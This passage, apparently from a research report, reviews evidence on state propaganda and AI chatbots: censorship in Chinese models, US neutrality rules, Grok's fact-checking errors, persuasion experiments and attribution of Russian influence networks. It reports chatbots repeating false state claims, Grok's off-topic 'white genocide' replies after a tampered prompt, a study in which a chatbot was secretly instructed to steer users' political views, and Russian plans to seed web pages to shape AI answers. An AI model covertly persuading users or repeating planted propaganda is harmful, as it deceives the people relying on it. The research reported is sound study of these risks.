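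Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of the law from other causes. The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese training text doesn't explain the refusals. On 30 questions about less sensitive subjects, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't refusing simply because they were less capable. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect and refused least of the Chinese models, though its academic origins could also explain this.

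Pan and Xu's comparisons make the law the most likely main cause of the refusals, though they do not claim to have proved this. They declare that they own shares in American technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, and say this did not influence the study. Another peer-reviewed study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used a program that recognises sanitised Chinese text and found signs of censorship in every model it tested. The program was 91 per cent accurate, so small differences between models could be errors.

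The US government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

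CAISI's results are useful, but CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

NIST's next test, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This seems to conflict with Colville and colleagues' finding that the downloadable Kimi followed the government's line closely even in English. But they concentrated on subjects where the party tolerates no dissent, whereas CAISI averaged over a larger set of questions, so Kimi could follow the party closely on Xinjiang and still have a low average.

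CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, says that Chinese systems' ideological alignment with the party is "deepening with every new model". CAISI's results do not fit such a steady trend. The most censored model it had tested by December 2025 was a DeepSeek release from May 2025, even though it had also tested the later V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covered only capability and cost. Waight and colleagues' replication provides better evidence of that model's politics, and found it the most pro-China of the models compared.

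The most recent large comparison comes from NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in finding failures. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested seven Chinese and ten Western chatbots on false pro-China claims. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk them 53 per cent of the time and the Western ones 24 per cent. Mediaweek (2026), an Australian trade publication, gives the refusal rates. If every failure was either a refusal or a repetition of the claim, as in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, subtracting the refusal rates from the failure rates gives the rates of repetition.

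| | Seven Chinese chatbots | Ten Western chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to debunk the claim | 53% | 24% |
| Declined to answer | 24% | 0.5% |
| Repeated the claim (by subtraction) | about 29% | about 23.5% |

Refusals account for about four fifths of the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots repeated the false claims only slightly more often than the Western ones did. NewsGuard can reasonably call a refusal a failure because it does not help a user who wants the truth, but a refusal does not lead the user to believe something false.

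Some of the repeated claims could still do damage. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek whether China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025, it wrongly answered yes. A shipping company that relied on that answer could have made an expensive mistake.

### Open weights, local law and Western slants

Open weights make Chinese models easier to examine than most leading American ones. Anyone can download Kimi and test it without Moonshot's filter, while outsiders can use Claude or ChatGPT only through the companies that run them. People can also experiment on an open model and change it, though they cannot tell from the weights which texts or political instructions went into it.

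CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether censorship passes from one model to another through distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash either refused sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. One DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that China had detention camps for Uyghurs, but the model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

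CTGT used 152 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was about China and the other was similar but did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers consider the technique safe, although the ones it sells do not use Chinese models.

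Colville and colleagues found that no attempt to retrain or "de-censor" a Chinese model had removed all the guidance. Both findings can be true. A distilled model learns from a sample of the original's answers, and CTGT designed its version for financial work. NurAI and Abeja's model started from the Chinese models' weights, which may preserve slant that no one thought to test for. Developers can therefore remove much of the slant, but they have to look for it first, and many won't know enough about Chinese politics to do so.

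It would also be unfair to assume that every guided answer reflects its developer's beliefs. A company that refuses to correct violations can lose the right to operate its service in China. Its engineers may dislike the rules but have no lawful way to ignore them if they want customers at home.

Western models are slanted too, since their developers also choose the training text and set the rules for good answers. Lin and Blachez found that Western models can also pass on Chinese claims. Agreement with Western chatbots is therefore a poor test of neutrality. The fairer criticism of the Chinese models is that the law prevents their developers from correcting certain slants, and users abroad may not know which subjects the law covers.

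### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

The US government has also defined what a neutral model is. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

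The American order points to a real problem, an AI system that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures users requested. But the order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI, and it gives no example of a conservative dogma. Americans disagree about how far systemic racism exists, so a rule that treats the concept as dogma takes a side. The Chinese and American texts both call for accuracy and objectivity, and in both cases the government decides which ideas violate them.

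China's rules cover every AI service that a company offers to the mainland public, while the American order covers only what federal agencies buy. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems and says that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models on the private market. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not bind agencies when they use free open-source models, though it advises them to check such models first. Many Chinese models are free and open-source, although agencies may have other reasons to avoid them.

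China also puts more pressure on companies to comply than the United States does. A Chinese company must complete its filing before launch, and if it refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend its service. An American company can turn down the federal contract and sell the same model to other customers. If it accepts the contract and breaks the terms, it gets time to fix the problem before the agency can cancel the contract and charge it for removing the model.

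The American order also lets developers build in ideological judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", and they can comply by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model. Chinese companies give their keyword lists to the regulator but don't publish them, so users can't see which subjects the filters cover.

Enforcement of the American order looks fairly light. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance bans no particular model and mainly requires companies to provide information. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to ExecutiveGov. By May, the Department of Energy (2026) was telling its staff to put the principles into all new orders for language models. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that companies may evaluate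 their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

The order could still affect people who never use a government chatbot. Crowell & Moring points out that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its conditions can influence how companies design their products. A developer that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract. It is unclear whether any developer has done so.

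## Whether people believe a claim more when a machine makes it

In experiments that change only whether a message seems to come from an AI or a person, people are about equally persuaded either way. Their opinion of the chatbot's politics matters more. A chatbot that repeats propaganda still hides where the claim came from, and many people ask chatbots to settle arguments, most visibly on the social network X (formerly Twitter).

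### Grok as a public fact-checker

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, in a conversation. Someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually gets a public answer within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 per cent of all requests to the two bots.

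Some users who tag Grok on a post don't want an answer, and some only want to mock whoever wrote it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and classed about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51 per cent of the posts true.

Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence, so in about seven answers out of ten a reader could not see whose information Grok was passing on. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek and colleagues (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges and found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, so a wrong answer may mislead few people besides the person who asked.

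Grok's best-known mistakes concern wars. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, it misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. It also said a burning building in Nepal was "likely" Pakistan's response to Indian strikes, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025).

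The following month Israel and Iran went to war, and an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31 per cent of the early answers confirmed that it showed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Its accuracy improved once X displayed a community note, a correction that users write and rate, because Grok began citing the note. The later answers therefore repeated the opinion of other X users, though a reader could mistake them for a machine's independent judgement.

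Grok also told one user that Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military and told another that it wasn't. X labelled the account as commentary.

In the 2026 war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition, Grok made mistakes that didn't consistently favour either side. Pro-government Iranian accounts shared a video that supposedly showed Iranian strikes destroying parts of Israel. The video showed an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza, but Grok said it was filmed in Tehran, according to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that Grok had dismissed a genuine video of fires in Tehran as footage of a wildfire, an error that can help a propagandist as much as a false confirmation can.

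Grok also cited professional fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 mentions of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, in Grok's replies between the start of the war on 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April. The count shows that Grok was finding reliable pages during the war, though not how many of its replies were correct.

Journalists report the worst errors, so these cases are a poor guide to how often Grok is wrong. Renault, Mosleh and Rand hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that on those posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent). Both figures are low because even experts often disagree about whether a post is true, misleading or somewhere in between.

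### The day Grok kept talking about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every question.

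According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the person who changed Grok's prompt had bypassed the company's review process. SpaceDaily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

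Nothing in xAI's account involves a government, but a state could do the same with help from one employee who had the right access. Users noticed this change within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

### Officials who quote a chatbot

Sadeghi reported that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots in this way. Few well-documented cases involve a named official, and the clearest comes from Venezuela.

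In September 2025 President Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had given Trump an AI-generated video as proof, and added "thus proven" in brackets. His evidence, quoted in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, was an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the answer, the video was "most likely" AI-generated and the explosion looked like a "simplified, almost cartoonish animation". Gizmodo reported that Ñáñez seemed to have copied the answer into a series of posts.

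Gemini had given only a probability, but the minister presented it as proof. His government soon relied on the strike being real. The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and that Venezuelan investigators had found the victims' families, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*.

Venezuela's government had good reason to quote an American company's chatbot when accusing the United States of lying, because nobody would suspect the chatbot of favoring Venezuela. But there is no evidence that quoting Gemini persuaded anyone. Readers could also see that a minister had chosen and posted the answer, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone who asked Gemini directly.

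Chatbots don't always give the answers a state wants. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev called the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex a "terrible coward" for dodging questions. Igor Ashmanov, a member of Russia's Human Rights Council, said "the child should have one answer" and objected to chatbots that tell children there are two versions of the killings in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022.

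### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar listed mental shortcuts that people use to judge information online. One of them, the machine heuristic, rests on a stereotype of machines as objective and precise. In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea with 160 people who were booking flights through an online agent. Those who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent, but no more willing to give them to a human one.

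If people apply the heuristic to propaganda, they should find the same claim more accurate when they think a machine made it. The difference should be largest among people who hold the stereotype most strongly.

The heuristic may apply poorly to politics, however. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that people also think of machines as cold and calculating. That does little harm in technical work, but it conflicts with what people expect from someone who wants to discuss politics. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign's planned approach by either a person or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people rated the chatbot worse on five of six measures, including how acceptable the approach was and how far they would trust the organisation behind it.

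That result applies to campaigns that contact voters with a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a news story has chosen to consult a machine and may not think of the answer as a political message.

*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) tested the heuristic more directly, in news writing. People judged AI journalists to be less biased than human ones, as the heuristic predicts, but they trusted the human journalists more. People may trust a reporter for being on the scene, caring about the subject or having a reputation to lose, none of which applies to an AI journalist.

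Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, under the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the objectivity of machines rated the tweet as more credible, more accurate and less biased. The type of profile made no significant difference overall.

This does not fit the theory well, because a belief about machines should not make a human journalist more credible. The questions about machines may have partly measured how readily people trust information in general. The expected gap between the human and the bot did appear among people who held the belief about machines most strongly, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The four groups averaged fewer than 60 people each, so the study could also have missed a modest effect.

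### The label and the argument

People can rate a source as credible without changing their minds, so the better experiments measure opinions before and after people read a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four messages. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

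The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who thought an AI had written the message moved 1.04 points less than those who thought a person had, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. So if an AI label makes a message more persuasive than a human expert's name does, the advantage is probably less than a point, compared with almost ten for the message itself.

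Older readers were an exception and responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and both labels described the author as an expert. Labels naming an ordinary chatbot and an anonymous blogger might have produced a larger difference.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found the same with conversations. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, a version of Claude argued that immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human. People who talked to Claude became 0.36 points more supportive on a five-point scale than people who watched an unrelated video, and more than half of that effect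 remained five weeks later. Whether Claude had called itself human or AI changed support by 0.00 points at first and 0.02 later.

Some participants may have realised that the "human" was a chatbot, which would make the label seem less important than it is. Gallegos and colleagues checked for this, and most of their readers believed the label they saw.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Its 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies coverage by political leaning, and a third saw the same labels reversed. The fourth group saw no verdicts or labels. The headlines also carried varying numbers of likes and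 shares, which had no measurable effect.

People rated headlines much higher when ChatGPT called them accurate and much lower when it called them inaccurate. Its verdicts influenced political groups fairly evenly, while conservatives gave less weight to Ground News. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the Ground News labels raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. ChatGPT's main advantage was in making people more willing to share the headlines.

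The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of its verdict. "Inaccurate" is more relevant than "leans left" to whether a reader should believe a headline, whoever gives the verdict. To isolate the machine's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same verdicts from a human fact-checker.

The study is still good evidence that people follow a chatbot's verdict when they see one. They may also follow a wrong verdict. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

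### When a chatbot seems to take sides

The experiments that swap a human label for an AI one don't test whether chatbots benefit from seeming neutral, because readers may have thought the human expert was neutral too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) kept the chatbot the same and changed what people believed about its politics.

The 2,144 Americans in their experiment each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. The conversation lasted three rounds. Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four introductions:

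- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and are not "definitive sources of truth".
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Republicans read that it leaned left, and Democrats that it leaned right.
- A fourth group read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

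On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group but by only 0.86 in the group that read about Altman. This stronger warning therefore reduced the change by 28 per cent, while the warning about training data alone reduced it by 23 per cent. In the control group, 34 per cent of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about Altman.

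The general warning made no measurable difference. Many chatbots carry a similar notice that they can make mistakes, and this result suggests such notices do little to make users more sceptical. People became more resistant only when the warning specified which side the chatbot favoured.

This is the most direct evidence that perceived neutrality matters, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random. The groups were therefore alike except for what they had read, and they talked to the same model under the same instructions. If the researchers had instead asked people whether they considered ChatGPT neutral, those who said yes might have been more trusting in other ways. In the conversations, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they engaged with ChatGPT's arguments in order to resist them.

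The 28 per cent may be an underestimate. The researchers chose people who held a mistaken belief at least moderately, and some people who answer firmly once will answer more mildly the next time, whatever happens in between. Every group had the persuasive conversation, so the experiment can't separate this drift from persuasion. The drift should be similar in all four groups, so it shouldn't affect the 0.34-point gap between them, but that gap would be a larger share of the change that ChatGPT caused.

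| Experiment | Effect of the message or conversation | Effect of changing what people believed about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 9.74 points out of 100 | AI label instead of human: −1.04, not significant |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | Chatbot says it is human instead of AI: 0.00 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 | Stronger party-bias warning: −0.34 |

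DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a chatbot loses influence when people stop considering it neutral. It doesn't prove the machine heuristic, because it doesn't show that a chatbot starts with more influence than a person would have. A warning that a human economist favoured the opposing party might have reduced that economist's influence just as much. Even after the stronger warning, almost three quarters of the change remained.

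Some chatbots are already losing their neutral image. Renault and colleagues found that people's responses to a fact-check split along party lines when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it was from Perplexity. A government that wanted its claims to look neutral would therefore gain more from some chatbots than from others, depending on the audience.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

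All these experiments ensured that participants saw the message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed one group's chatbot. For the next eight weeks, it argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. If the user had no view, it argued for a randomly chosen side.

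The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks. At the end, one group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, much like those in the earlier experiments.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the covert arguments, a change that could be due to chance.

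One reason for the gap is that people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. After five weeks, so few people had encountered it that the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page.

But lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The average effect on a group is the share of people the message reaches multiplied by its effect on those people. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. It was actually 0.034, which implies that the people reached moved by only about 0.068, less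 than a fifth as far.

The covert messages were weaker in several ways. They contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they came up while the user was busy with something else. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. People who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours seemed to have changed their opinions more than the rest, which would be consistent with the effect fading. This is only suggestive, because those people may already have differed from the others.

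Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

The chatbot's hints were also less discreet than the researchers had intended. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They note that retraining the model to be more persuasive, or feeding it biased sources, might have had a larger effect.

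### Asking about a story instead of hearing an opinion

The eight-week experiment is the best available guide to what would happen if a developer, perhaps under pressure from a government, told its chatbot to slip political arguments into daily conversations. It fits the other routes less well, because the Pravda network and the front organisations affect answers to questions that users have already decided to ask. Someone who asks whether Ukraine's president bought a yacht will probably read the answer with some attention.

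Political questions are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent on elections or voting. People who bring up politics tend to be the most interested in it and are usually the hardest to persuade.

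These researchers were trying to change people's opinions about policy, but propaganda often makes a factual claim about an event the user knows nothing about, such as who shelled a monastery. A user with no earlier view to defend might accept a false answer more easily than an argument against basic income, or might forget it. We can't tell from these experiments, because none of them tested whether people who read a state's false story in a chatbot's answer believed it later.

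They also compared the chatbot with a human expert, but the relevant comparison is with the government that made the claim. A chatbot only has to be more convincing than that government to launder the claim successfully. The finding that people respond to an AI much as they respond to a policy expert is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since a foreign ministry would benefit from a policy expert's credibility.

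The party-bias warnings DiGiuseppe and Robison tested give a rough idea of how much influence a state might keep by hiding a source. If learning that a claim came from a foreign government reduced its effect as much as those warnings did, hiding that fact would preserve about a quarter of the claim's influence. The figure could be much higher for an audience that distrusts the government, or close to zero for one that doesn't. An experiment could measure it by comparing the effect of a claim in a chatbot's unsourced answer with the effect of the same claim in a state outlet. A third group could read a chatbot's answer that named the outlet and the government behind it, to test whether naming the source makes people as cautious as reading the claim in the outlet itself.

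## Identifying the state behind a source

A chatbot can warn users that a government is behind a source only if somebody has found this out. Investigators call this work attribution. It usually requires identifying who runs a website, who pays them, and which government is behind the payer. There is often too little public evidence to complete the last step.

### Traces, habits and leaks

Technical evidence is the easiest to collect. Investigators can often look up when someone registered a website's domain name and which other sites share its server. They also compare the code of the pages, including the small icon in the browser tab. One shared feature proves little, since thousands of unrelated customers may use the same hosting company, but several unusual shared features are hard to explain by chance.

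Accounts that repeatedly post the same text within seconds of each other probably have one operator, and a clumsy translation can reveal the original language. But these clues can mislead, because anyone can copy Russian state media, and someone who wanted Russia blamed could imitate a known Russian operation.

To learn who gave the orders, investigators usually need documents, payment records or an insider. In November 2026, hackers published files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow who had talked of changing "worldwide AI". *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed him. Storm-1516 is a campaign that uses fake news sites and doctored videos.

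Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, explains how the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked the files. Reporters compared samples with other data, and one person whose email appeared in the leak confirmed sending it to Dougan, so the files are probably genuine. But CORRECTIV's anonymous source said they were incomplete, and somebody may have chosen what to leave out. Bernhard cites American and European authorities for the link between the think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

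Leaks can also reveal intent, which nobody has proved for the Pravda network. *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. One planning document says that a project aimed at Germany had created 200,000 web pages, and sets a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Another proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia with pro-Russian changes to the most-read pages. Bloomberg's reporters found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended.

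A contractor has reason to exaggerate its results, so these files are better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what it achieved. They also connect the campaign to the government more directly than evidence from web servers can. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, says that a key figure in the agency's campaign works in the Kremlin's information department. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) lists Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind the Doppelgänger operation.

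### How investigators state their confidence

US intelligence agencies state how probable a conclusion is separately from how good the evidence for it is. They express probability with words such as "likely", which their standards define as 55 to 80 per cent, and the quality of the evidence as high, moderate or low confidence. An analyst might think something very likely but have low confidence in the estimate, because one new document could change it.

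Many companies use no formal scale of confidence, so readers have to pay attention to the wording. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) says that a campaign aimed at Africa and Britain "originated in Russia" and "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". The company is fairly definite about the country, is less so about the kind of organisation, and names no client. A newspaper that blamed the Kremlin on this basis would be claiming more than OpenAI did.

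### From a French website to a company in Crimea

VIGINUM, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, named it "Portal Kombat". Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes an investigation that started from a single website, pravda-fr, aimed at French readers.

The site had four sister sites, for German, Polish, Spanish and English readers, with the same page code, design and outgoing links. All five shared one address on a server in Russia. The German site was registered in February 2023 and the other four on a single day that June.

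The sites' design resembled that of 41 Russian-language sites, mostly about Ukrainian towns, created between April and December 2022. Both groups used the same browser-tab icon, and their server addresses were close together. VIGINUM requested pravda-fr's page from each of 255 addresses in the range that the 41 sites used, and one of them returned it. It concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the two groups belonged to the same infrastructure. By following the server addresses, it found 147 more sites about Russian and Ukrainian towns, some dating from 2013, which brought the total to 193.

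These dates probably explain why later reports give different ages for the network, since some seem to date it from the German site and others from the first Ukrainian ones.

The posting patterns suggested that software ran the sites. The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, and the French Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day, but never more than nine times in an hour. Mistakes suggested that the operators spoke Russian. One article called the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column", and some videos for French and German audiences still had Russian titles.

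VIGINUM found the names of a company and its head in archived copies of the oldest sites. Copies from 2016 onwards credited "development and technical support" to TigerWeb, a web company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Copies from 2014 gave an email address belonging to TigerWeb's head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The credit and the email address had since disappeared from the sites.

The logo and email tied TigerWeb only to the oldest sites, which its developers might have built and then handed over. But the company's website had a link for the city of Luhansk that led to a page naming one of the sites from 2022. This connected TigerWeb to the newer group, which shared infrastructure with pravda-fr.

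A year later, DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed the connection. DFRLab found the logo on archived pages too, which mainly corroborated VIGINUM's evidence. It also found a customer review of TigerWeb in the name of one of the sites, a Crimean news portal, whose writer said, "I ordered the creation of a news aggregator of Crimea." The review suggests that TigerWeb had a client, but it doesn't identify the client, and companies sometimes write their own reviews.

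### What VIGINUM did not prove

VIGINUM also looked for links to the Russian state and found several suggestive ones:

- Shevchenko had worked in 2015 and 2016 for a technology enterprise under Crimea's information ministry.
- On X, 304 automated accounts connected with Doppelgänger had shared six Pravda articles.
- TigerWeb created few sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018. So did Inforos, a network that the United States says the GRU runs.

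Each of these links has an innocent explanation, or at least one that implies a weaker connection. A former employer isn't necessarily a client, bots can share an article without its publisher's involvement, and two companies may expand and pause for separate reasons. VIGINUM said it could not formally confirm a direct link with Inforos, and offered only the hypothesis that TigerWeb worked for an operator "whose identity is not known at this stage". It did establish that "at least one Russian actor" was involved, which was enough for it to call the network foreign digital interference.

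In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) goes further than VIGINUM, linking both to "actions and policies attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". But its stated reasons mostly repeat VIGINUM's description of the sites, and mention no order, contract or payment from Moscow. European governments may have intelligence they haven't published. The public evidence shows that a Russian company built and ran a network that serves the Russian government's interests. It is plausible that the government directs the network, but nobody has shown this publicly.

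### What AI companies can see

AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, because some propagandists type their plans into a chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. The people running the accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and had it polish their work reports, which revealed their precautions. Reports of this kind helped expose the Russian-run research centre in Latin America.

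An AI company can see only what happens on its own service. The people behind Stop News made videos with other companies' AI tools, and OpenAI describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model. An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no user account to investigate. Outsiders can't check most of what OpenAI reports because they can't see the conversations.

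DFRLab notes that in 2024 Google's analysts identified Glassbridge, the network of Chinese public relations firms. Meta used its own records to link the fake Swiss biologist's supporters to employees of a Chinese security company.

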